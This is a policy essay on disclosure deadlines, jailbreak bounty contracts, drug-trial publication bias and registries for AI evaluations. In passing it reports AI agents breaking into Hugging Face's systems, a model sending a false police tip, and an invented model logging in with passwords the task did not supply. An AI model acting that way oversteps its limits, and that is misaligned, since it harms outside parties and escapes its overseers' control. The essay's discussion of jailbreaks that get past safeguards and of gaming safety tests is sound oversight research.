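Shorter deadlines create problems, many of them for the people who maintain free software. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. The same article cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Project Zero is phasing in its change because vendors warned that an abrupt one would expose users to unpatched flaws, and that companies with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying.

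Project Zero used to play down the first of these dangers. It argued that publishing a few unpatched flaws made little difference to attackers, because each was usually only one part of a working attack and the rest took considerable skill to build. That argument is weaker now that models can do some of the skilled work.

A deadline's effect also depends on whether the finder enforces it. Anthropic disclosed that some of the serious flaws it had reported were still unpublished after its 90-day limit, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been considerate, but a vendor that notices such delays has less reason to hurry.

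### A model of the vendor's choice

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyses how long the embargo should last. In its model, a public-spirited planner sets the length of the embargo, and a vendor then decides when to release its patch. A quicker repair costs the vendor more. Users lose money to attackers until the patch arrives, but the vendor bears only part of this loss, for example through lost sales. It therefore tends to release the patch later than is best for society as a whole.

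An invented example shows how a deadline helps. Suppose a repair costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes, so a 30-day repair costs $120,000 and a 60-day repair costs $60,000. Until the flaw is patched, users lose $4,000 a day if it is secret and $20,000 a day if it is public. The vendor pays for the repair and a quarter of the users' losses, and chooses the repair time that minimizes its own total cost.

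| Policy | Day the vendor patches | Cost of repair | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secrecy | 60 | $60,000 | $240,000 | $300,000 |
| Immediate publication | 27 | $134,000 | $537,000 | $671,000 |
| Publication after 30 days | 30 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Publication after 10 days | 27 | $134,000 | $377,000 | $511,000 |

If the flaw will stay secret permanently, patching it on day 60 costs the vendor $120,000, including its share of the users' losses. If the finder will publish on day 30, patching on day 60 would cost the vendor $240,000, while patching on day 30 costs $150,000. So the vendor meets the deadline, and attackers never have a published flaw to exploit before there is a patch.

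A deadline can be too short, as the last row shows. Missing a 10-day deadline costs the vendor less than meeting it, so the flaw is public and unpatched for more than two weeks, and the total cost is higher than under permanent secrecy. Vendors described this danger to Project Zero. The right deadline also changes as AI improves. If attackers find secret flaws sooner, each day of embargo does users more harm, and if models make repairs cheaper, vendors can meet an earlier date.

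Arora, Telang and Xu found that a longer embargo does not always lead to a better patch. Their finding addresses an objection vendors may raise, that haste produces bad patches.

### Does publication speed up repairs, and does it help attackers?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued vulnerabilities, to estimate how publishing a flaw affected when vendors patched it. Publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of patching a secret flaw on any given day would have an even chance of patching it within 69 days. Raising the daily chance to 2.5% would cut that to 28 days. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker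 than companies that kept their code private.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software research, plotted the same research group's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly known flaws went unpatched for longer than those known only to the vendor, which seems to contradict the 2010 estimate. But a simple plot mixes serious flaws with minor ones. If finders report the most serious flaws to vendors privately, and vendors fix those first, private reporting will seem to work better than it does. The 2010 estimate is more convincing because it accounts for severity, though it too describes a period when attackers worked much more slowly.

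Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, found that vendors responded quickly to immediate publication, but that attacks also became more frequent. Together, the studies support delaying publication to give the vendor time to act before attackers learn about the flaw, but they do not show whether the delay should be 30 days or 90.

### Contracts that remove the deadline

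Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. If the finder has to sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part, she gives up the power to publish, and the company can again wait as long as it likes to fix the flaw.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the restrictions on researchers who report jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round an AI model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer judges her finding against criteria she cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, findings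 and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a researcher who has signed could even warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

They found no suitable channel at most other developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes or have no such programme. Google points users to the feedback buttons in its products, where they cannot describe a method and receive no acknowledgement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

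Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in the matter. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. But they quote the developers' own contract terms, and Gleave's experience suggests that good connections give researchers only limited influence. He reports that developers listen to his organisation but dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act.

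One of Anthropic's programmes shows that a developer can manage without a blanket ban. Anyone who finds a jailbreak that gets its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks can report it without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the American government had reportedly suspended access to the model over an alleged jailbreak of this kind. The subject may matter too, since a transcript that explains how to build a chemical weapon is still dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak. That is a good reason to keep the transcript secret permanently, but not to hide that the jailbreak existed or how long the developer took to block it.

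Anthropic's new 30-day deadline doesn't change the position of these researchers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, it applies to flaws that Anthropic reports to others, and not generally to those that outsiders report to Anthropic. Anthropic's weapons bounty sets no publication date for flaws in the company's own systems.

### Proposals for AI flaws

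*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) has already proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to AI. Its system would handle reports of AI capabilities that could seriously threaten security or public safety, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. A coordinator in the US government would collect reports from developers and other finders, some of them compulsory, and pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. In one scenario, testers discover before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and the developer use that ability to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

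The proposal borrowed the coordinator from software security, but it aimed to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learned of a capability, whereas a publication deadline limits that time. This made some sense, because a capability is often not a defect that the developer can repair, and society may need years to prepare for it. But if nobody sets a date for publication, the public has to trust that the defenders are using the time well.

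*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses more on outside researchers. It calls for standard flaw reports, developer-run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws, shared infrastructure to send a report to everyone it affects, and legal safe harbours for researchers. Testing a model's safeguards can break the developer's terms of use, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation.

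Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let non-disclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. They propose that an independent clearinghouse later grade reports, notify every affected developer at once under a limited embargo, and publish how long each took to respond. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage.

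### What should start and end the embargo?

Publication deadlines for software flaws work best when one vendor can write a patch and users can install it. Flaws in AI models often don't fit this pattern, because retraining may make a behaviour rarer without eliminating it. If a developer retrained the model that made nine log-ins in 300 runs, and testers then saw two, they could reasonably disagree about whether the flaw was fixed. Such disputes already arise over ordinary software, and they are one reason Project Zero has stopped making publication depend on a repair. If a rule let AI developers keep a flaw secret until they had fixed it, some flaws might never be published.

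Google also says that jailbreaks require long-term work and are unsuited to disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. If they are right, a deadline would still encourage useful repairs, even if it could not guarantee complete ones.

The same jailbreak may work on several developers' models. If the finder tells only one developer and publishes after it has responded, she exposes the other developers' users. She could instead report it to every developer she believes is affected, all on the same day and with the same deadline. But a larger group is more likely to leak. CERT/CC shares reports fairly widely with people it trusts, while Project Zero generally refuses to share them beyond the vendor because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

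The hardest case is a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can release a corrected version, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded, and someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one. Faulty computer chips are the nearest precedent. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in widely used processors, but it could expect most owners to want the protective updates. A published attack method may keep working on a downloaded model for as long as anyone has a copy of the old version.

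The deadline should probably run from the date of the report, since the developer cannot postpone or dispute that date. What the finder publishes at the deadline can depend on what readers could do with it. In an extension of their model, Arora, Telang and Xu found that the embargo should be shorter if some users can protect themselves without a patch. In the invented case, companies that use the AI model can protect themselves by removing stored passwords from their files, so they would benefit from a full account of the log-ins within weeks. Members of the public can do very little to protect themselves with the details of a weapons jailbreak, so the method could stay secret for much longer, provided that someone other than the developer periodically reviews the decision.

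Even then, the finder could publish the model's name, the date of the report, the general kind of harm and whether the developer had responded. Project Zero already releases some of this within about a week. Publishing these facts early is especially useful for models with downloadable weights, because companies running their own copies have to decide whether to add safeguards or switch to another model, and the developer may not know who those companies are.

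## Medicines: results known to the regulator and results published

Someone who finds a software flaw can publish it if the vendor does nothing, but a doctor who suspects that a drug trial failed usually can't publish the results, because the company that ran the trial holds the data. In the United States, the company must give the data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the medicines regulator, when it applies to sell the drug. The FDA therefore holds a nearly complete private record of the trials behind each approval, and researchers have compared that record with the results published in medical journals.

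Concealing trial results can harm patients. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* reports that SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, concealed findings that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application. They state in advance what they will measure and how they will analyse it, then report the results as planned and submit the raw data. A company therefore cannot leave a failed trial out of the application, or switch to a more flattering measure after seeing the results.

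Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials with what journals had published. They examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, in which 12,564 patients took either the drug or a placebo. They noted whether the FDA had judged each trial positive, negative or questionable. In a questionable trial, the drug had typically failed on the main measure but succeeded on several secondary ones. They then looked for a journal article on each trial, and if they found none, they sent the company a certified letter.

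| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive, against that judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 36 trials that were not positive, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. Nine of those 11 articles omitted the failed main result, and the other two put a better result ahead of it. In the published articles, 94% of trials were reported as positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's files.

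The published results also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues measured this with an effect size, which is the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's records. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, that would raise the drugs' apparent advantage over placebo from about 2.5 points to 3.3. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

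When Turner and colleagues combined the trials of each drug, all 12 drugs still beat the placebo, so the FDA may well have been right to approve them. But a doctor weighing a drug's benefits against its side effects was relying on an inflated estimate of the benefits, while the FDA had a better estimate in its files.

The study could not show whether companies never submitted their failed trials or journals rejected them. It also counted some trials as unpublished when they had appeared only in articles that covered several trials, and it did not examine safety results.

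Turner's team could make the comparison only because outsiders could obtain the FDA's reviews. Colleagues had got the reviews for eight older drugs through freedom-of-information requests, and the FDA had put those for the other four online. Researchers could not make a similar comparison with AI developers' confidential reports to California, which are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

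### The newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials were positive, and all 15 of these were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with their disappointing results plainly stated, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The journals' exaggeration of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and almost disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

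Six of the remaining eight trials were never published. The other two were published only in a single article, which pooled their results and departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out. Neither trial had succeeded alone, but the pooled result looked positive.

None of the six unpublished trials in Turner and colleagues' list has a public registry number, whereas all 22 trials with a number reached a journal in some form, including the two reported misleadingly. This fits the idea that companies find it harder to keep a trial unpublished once outsiders know it exists, but it is weak evidence of cause because the unregistered trials may have been older. Turner and colleagues think policy changes played a major role in the improvement, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway.

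### Registering trials, then publishing results

Reformers dealt with registration first, because people outside the company can't notice that a trial's results are missing if they don't know the trial has started. A registry entry also records the trial's main outcome measure, so readers can see whether the company later changed it.

The American government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials that had been registered before they began. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 legally required the organisations responsible for many trials to register them and post the results.

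Sponsors generally have one year after they finish collecting data on the main measure to post a trial's results. According to *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026), they must post tables showing how many patients took part and dropped out, the results on the main and secondary measures, and the harmful events. The law exempts Phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people, and small feasibility studies of medical devices. A sponsor can also obtain a delay while its product awaits approval, which works much like an embargo. The Good Men Project cites an estimate that the law covers a little less than a quarter of all trials.

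The European Medicines Agency publishes longer documents, the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications. Under its Policy 0070, which took effect in 2015, it releases them once it has decided on the application. Companies must first remove details that would identify patients. The policy treats clinical data as generally not commercially confidential. Companies may propose to redact commercially confidential information, but they must justify each redaction, and the agency decides whether to accept it. In California, by contrast, AI developers decide for themselves what to redact. Publication also depends on having staff to run it. The agency suspended most of it in 2018, as it prepared to leave London after Brexit, and restarted it only in 2023.

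Since July 2025 the FDA has published over 200 partly redacted letters explaining why it turned down a drug. An analyst told BioSpace that companies can no longer easily misrepresent those reasons to investors (*FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*, 2026). Eva Temkin, a lawyer, contends that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations (RAPS, *FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors*, 2026).

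### How many sponsors obey the law

The government took ten years to complete the detailed rules for the 2007 law, and the first results under them were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked every trial whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 40.9% had reported results on time, 63.8% had reported them at all, and 1,523 had not reported them.

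Companies were much more likely than universities to report on time. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, at 31.4%. Missing results therefore do not always mean that someone is hiding bad news. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), an article by a campaign group, argues that academics often neglect unsuccessful trials because publishing them does nothing for their careers. But neglect alone would not explain why positive antidepressant trials were almost always published and negative ones rarely were.

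The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial, and DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion. They found no record of any fines. In 2018 an FDA official told them that the agency preferred voluntary compliance.

The FDA (2026) estimated in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had not reported results. TranspariMED cites a figure of 21.5% from an independent tracker. Both are lower than the 36% missing in 2019, but the methods may differ, and late results gradually reduce the percentage even if sponsors are no more punctual. News coverage in 2026 also mentions that 59% of trials miss the deadline. That figure matches the 2019 data, so it is probably not a new measurement.

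The FDA begins enforcement privately with a "pre-notice", which gives the sponsor a chance to correct the problem. If the sponsor does not correct it, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which it publishes, and after another 30 days it can seek a fine. Reports published up to early November 2026 counted only eight formal notices since 2017 and no fines. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* on 25 November that the agency had sent notices to Duchesnay and Addex in October. The earlier counts may not include these two notices.

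The notices seem to work when the FDA sends them. UAEM, a campaign group that has petitioned the agency to impose fines, describes the first five as "highly successful in yielding compliance". Five cases are too few to predict what would happen across thousands of trials, but they suggest that the regulator could secure a good deal of compliance without going to court.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials whose results appeared to be missing or incomplete. It found these trials by searching the registry for those completed more than a year earlier, which it could not have done without compulsory registration. Nicholas DeVito told The Good Men Project that simply contacting sponsors might scare enough of them into reporting. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the agency to impose fines. TranspariMED,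 which had suggested the emails, plans to request the list of recipients and name those that still do not report.

The duty is harder to enforce because the law is unclear about which trials it covers. According to TranspariMED, FDA staff have to check the files on each trial to find out whether it is covered. Compliance seems to be better where the regulator has asked for a particular study. RAPS's *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes research on the further studies that the FDA requests when it approves a drug. Companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and had published the great majority of the results. One likely reason is that the companies and the FDA both know exactly which studies are due.

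### Side-effect reports

Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA, and manufacturers must pass on those they hear about. The agency publishes data from these reports but withholds the names of patients and of people who reported voluntarily. Readers rarely need names to notice that several patients developed the same liver problem. A trial's sponsor has a weaker claim to anonymity, since it designed the trial and profits from the drug.

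Raw counts of side-effect reports are misleading. Suppose a million people take a drug for a year, and one in 1,000 people their age has a heart attack each year. About 1,000 of them will have a heart attack even if the drug is harmless. If doctors report 100 of these cases, the reports do not show that the drug caused any of them. A rival drug with 100,000 users and 30 reports has a lower count but three times as many reports per user. As in aviation, the count also depends on how willing people are to report, which news coverage can change.

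A trial avoids these problems because its placebo group shows what would have happened without the drug. When a trial is missing, doctors therefore lack evidence that even many side-effect reports cannot replace.

Counts of AI incidents need similar caution. Anthropic accounts for more of the publicly known 2026 cases than Google does, but it also searched its old test sessions for them. Its models may be no more likely to break into computers than those of a company that searched less.

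### What registering an AI evaluation would involve

An AI developer's safety tests are more like drug trials than side-effect reports, because the developer chooses the test, runs it, and benefits if the model does well. Nobody publishes a list of the risk assessments that developers begin, so readers of the summaries California requires cannot tell whether any are missing.

The developer would register the test that produced the nine log-ins by filing an entry before running it. The entry would identify the version of the model, its tools and safeguards, and the number of runs (300). It would define a failure, perhaps as any use of a password that the task did not supply, and state what failure rate would delay the release and when the result would be posted. If the developer later changed any of this, the registry would keep both versions.

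| Selective practice | Among the antidepressant trials | In the invented AI test | What a reader could see in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a whole test | 23 of 74 older trials unpublished | The developer never mentions the 300 runs | An entry with no result |
| Changing the main measure | 11 articles led with a different, positive result | It counts only log-ins to real companies' machines, of which there were none | A different measure from the registered one |
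| Pooling | Two failed trials merged into one positive article | It averages the test with easier tasks that involve no passwords | Two tests registered separately |
| Reporting only the best batch | – | It reports 50 runs without a log-in | A plan for 300 runs |

The last practice is easy with AI because repeating a test takes little effort. If a model misuses a password to log in during 3% of runs, a batch of 50 runs has a 22% chance of containing no unauthorised log-ins. If the developer splits 300 runs into six such batches, the chance that at least one batch contains none rises to 77%. The developer could then truthfully report that the model completed 50 runs without an unauthorised log-in.

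In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate six AI developers, their customers and investors, and a regulator over 40 monthly rounds to study how companies respond to published tests. Each developer's published score on a test is the highest it has achieved so far, so a bad result never lowers it. This rule is meant to imitate how companies report scores in public, but it is an assumption, so the simulation cannot show how often real developers hide poor safety results. The researchers argue that the experience of clinical trials and aviation favours mandatory disclosure and independent audits, which companies' private incentives do not provide.

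### Objections to registering AI evaluations

Developers revise their tests often, sometimes every week, and registering every small experiment would make the important ones hard to find. American law on clinical trials deals with a similar problem by exempting Phase 1 trials. An AI rule could likewise cover only the tests that a developer relies on to justify a release or a public claim about safety.

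That exemption would be easier to abuse in AI. A drug company can't quietly run a large trial several times and register the one that worked, because each attempt takes years and involves hundreds of patients and many doctors. A developer could run an evaluation privately on Monday, see that the model passes, and register the same evaluation on Tuesday. Developers would need to tell the registry how many times they had already run the test on that model or an earlier version, and someone would need to be able to check the answer against their logs. Outside evaluators could reduce the problem by registering the tests they run.

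Experts also disagree about what AI tests should measure. Some would count any unauthorised log-in as a failure, while others would count only those that could cause harm. Turner and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They argued that a company that can choose among several measures after seeing the results will too often find a favourable one, but they did not claim that the measures agreed with the FDA were always the best. If a developer discovers a real fault in its registered measure, for example that the model had detected it was being tested, it could publish the results on both the old and new measures.

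A third objection is that competitors might learn about an unreleased model from its entry, or attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the developer. The registry could accept a sealed entry with a verifiable date and open it when the model is released. Entries for models that developers keep for internal use would need a fixed opening date, because they might otherwise stay sealed forever.

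ClinicalTrials.gov does not disclose whether a trial is part of an application for a new drug, because it treats that information as commercially confidential. That fact sometimes determines whether the sponsor has to post results, so DeVito and colleagues had to leave such trials out of their count. An AI registry could hide a model's name or training method for a time, but outsiders need to see which entries require a result and when it is due.

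Developers may also want to withhold the test questions, since a company that knows them can train its model to pass. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, keeping the questions and their weighting private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further from it on a few. Keeping the questions secret therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate score, but developers can still announce that the test exists.

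Registration might also lead developers to run fewer tests, a possibility that economists have modelled for other products. Developers that kept testing might still ignore the deadline for reporting results, as many trial sponsors have. Regulators would find the duty to report easier to enforce than the FDA has if the duty began with an event anyone can observe, such as the release of a model.

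## Can a duty to publish discourage testing and candour?

Supporters of confidentiality give three main reasons for keeping safety findings private. A company that has to publish bad results may run fewer tests, a frank report may help someone sue or prosecute the company that wrote it, and some details would help attackers or competitors. The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding parts of a finding, but the worries about testing and lawsuits are more serious, because if companies respond to a duty to publish by testing less or writing less down, regulators will know less too.

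### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Economists developed the argument about testing in work on ordinary products. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, described a paradox in which sellers test and disclose their results when disclosure is voluntary, and avoid testing only when it is mandatory. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, accounted for the cost of testing and asked which rule is better for society.

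Suppose, for example, that buyers will pay 10 for a product they know is safe and 0 for one they know is dangerous. Six products in ten are safe, but neither the firm nor its buyers can tell which ones without a test that costs the firm 2.

If firms must publish every result, buyers know that a firm with nothing to publish has not tested. They treat its product as average and pay 6. A firm that tests has a 60% chance of selling for 10 and a 40% chance of selling for 0, which also averages 6. But the test costs 2, leaving the firm with 4 on average, so it does better by not testing.

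If firms may stay silent, buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm skipped the test or failed it. Suppose they assume its product is dangerous and pay 0. The firm still gets 4 by testing and nothing by staying silent without a test, so it tests. All firms do the same, publishing good results and withholding bad ones, so buyers are right to treat silence as bad news. Buyers therefore learn which products are dangerous even though firms have no duty to publish.

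Buyers don't have to be this suspicious from the start. If they began by paying 6 for a product with no published result, a firm could test, charge 10 after a good result, and withhold a bad one and still get 6. It would average 6.4 after paying for the test, so it would still test.

| Rule | Firm's average return if it tests | Return if it does not | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must publish any result | 4 | 6 | Does not test |
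| It may stay silent, and buyers treat silence as bad news | 4 | 0 | Tests |
| It must test and publish | 4 | Not allowed | Tests |
| It must report privately, and the regulator takes no action | 4 | 0 | Tests |
| It must report privately, and the regulator withdraws dangerous products | 4 | 6 | Does not test |

A duty to test stops a firm from avoiding bad news by choosing not to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require firms to disclose what they learn.

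In this example, confidential reporting preserves the incentive to test only if the regulator does not use what it learns to stop sales. If the regulator does nothing that buyers can see, the firm faces the same choice as when it may stay silent, so it tests, and the regulator learns about every failure. But if the regulator takes dangerous products off the market, buyers can infer that a product still on sale has not failed a test. They will pay 6 for it, and the firm again does better by not testing.

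### What the model leaves out

In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, some firms find testing too expensive, so buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad results or never tested. Allowing silence therefore leads to more testing and more published good results than requiring disclosure, but it also leaves some buyers unaware of dangers that the firm knows about. They prove that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell which is better in a given case. Their paper can be a useful warning about publication duties, but it does not show that voluntary disclosure is preferable.

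The result depends mainly on buyers not knowing whether a silent firm has tested. If they knew, they would pay 6 for an untested product and 0 for one whose maker had tested it and said nothing. The firm would then avoid testing even if the law allowed silence. A public registry of AI evaluations would give buyers this information, so it could discourage testing unless the law made some tests compulsory.

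Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a firm cannot make its product safer after seeing the test result. AI developers often test in order to find faults they can repair. Suppose the firm in the example could spend 3 to make a dangerous product safe. Testing would then yield 6.8 on average, so the firm would test even if it had to publish the result. This holds for any repair that costs less than 5. Publication should therefore discourage testing most when faults are expensive or impossible to fix, and these may include some of the most serious ones.

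With the example's original numbers, society gains nothing from the test, because the product is worth 6 to buyers on average whether or not the firm spends 2 on testing. A test becomes worthwhile if someone uses the result to prevent harm, for example by repairing the product or keeping it away from people it could injure.

Those people may not be customers. Hugging Face had not bought the unreleased OpenAI model whose agents broke into its systems. Buyers may pay nearly as much for a model that mainly endangers other people as for a safer one, so publishing or withholding the findings would have little effect on its price. A developer that keeps a model for internal use has no buyers to reassure. In both cases the market gives the developer little reason to test, and a right to stay silent would not strengthen that reason much.

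Finally, the model treats each firm's product as unrelated to the others. But a jailbreak found in one AI system may work on several, so publishing it can also protect people who use competitors' products.

### Heart surgeons and sicker patients

California's publication rules are new, and outsiders cannot count the tests that developers decide not to run. American heart surgery provides better evidence of how organisations respond when they must publish results.

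New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published figures for both in November 1992. In *Is More Information Better*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared trends in these states with trends elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. They used records of elderly patients insured by the federal government, and measured how ill patients were by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year.

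After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were between 3.7% and 5.3% less ill relative to patients in other states. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals cannot easily turn away, showed no such change. This suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier patients. In a survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the published figures.

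Sicker patients did worse as a result. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, compared with a base rate of 5.5%. The evidence that more of them died is weaker, because the increase in deaths was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

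Meanwhile, the death rate among patients who did have bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point. Dranove and colleagues think this was because surgeons operated on healthier people, though earlier studies had taken similar falls as evidence of better care.

Publication also seems to have matched patients with hospitals better, since teaching hospitals treated more of the sickest heart attack patients. The study covered at most the first four years of publication, and Dranove and colleagues caution that hospitals might improve their care over a longer period. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post reviewing this and other research, concluded that report cards improve quality and affect the selection of patients only when they are public. Keeping the death rates confidential might have spared some sick patients but would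 also have given hospitals less reason to improve.

An AI developer could similarly avoid the tests its model is likely to fail. The developer in the invented case could swap the tasks that have stray passwords in their files for easier ones, and its published record would improve even though the model had not. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with a particular illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation, so that doctors have less control over who is counted. For AI, this would mean having someone other than the developer choose the tests and requiring the developer to publish all the results.

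### Minimum tests and regular reports

Arnold and Llerena support minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reporting by skipping the assessments. American drug regulation already combines a duty to test with a duty to publish. A company seeking FDA approval for a drug cannot skip a required trial to avoid publishing it.

Setting minimum testing requirements is difficult because regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but need not check whether the smoke is toxic. AI rules might similarly require a developer to test whether a model attacks other computers when told to, but not whether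 it does so unprompted.

Sellers may also choose tests that reveal little. The economics paper *Test Design* finds that simple pass-or-fail tests tend to dominate when sellers decide what information to provide. It argues that a planner could improve the information available and spend less on testing by setting a higher standard for certification. This supports making the tests hard enough to separate good models from mediocre ones, as well as making them compulsory.

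Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR and other evaluators that reporting on a regular schedule saves time and removes the incentive to rush assessments before a release. Regular reporting is also better suited to models that a company never releases. But a developer with no duty to test could still send an empty report every quarter.

Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for having looked for problems. This protects the incentive to test by keeping information about particular products from buyers. In the example, buyers already know that 40% of products are dangerous, so they would learn nothing from a combined report giving that figure. In practice, governments and researchers often don't know such figures and could learn a good deal from them, but anyone choosing between two AI models would learn much less.

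A general duty may be fairer than voluntary disclosure. Arnold and Llerena note that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. If every developer had to report, a company would no longer stand out merely for being open.

### Frank reports in court

A useful incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards were inadequate. Hoefer points out that the same facts would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. They might also help the company, because courts could use a good collection of reports to distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones.

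Anthropic's disclosure about the false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how the dates a company discloses can be used against it. According to Hoefer, the company detected the July tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the company for taking roughly two months to detect and report it. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done. A less forthcoming company might have given critics no dates to cite.

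A commentary on the AI Incident Database website describes a perverse incentive, in which the organisations best able to understand AI failures are the most reluctant to document them. Many companies instead collect user complaints, bug reports and notes about flaws in their models, which serve some of the same purposes without calling anything an incident or a harm. If a publication duty applied only to events that companies labelled as incidents, their lawyers would have a reason to discourage the label.

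The legal argument assumes that people write less when others may use their words against them. This is plausible, and the physicians who said they would report more under legal privilege seem to agree. But European aviation law suggests that people can be required to report and still be candid if the law protects them. American rules also protect pilots. Unlike a doctor or a pilot, an AI company can assign lawyers to write its reports.

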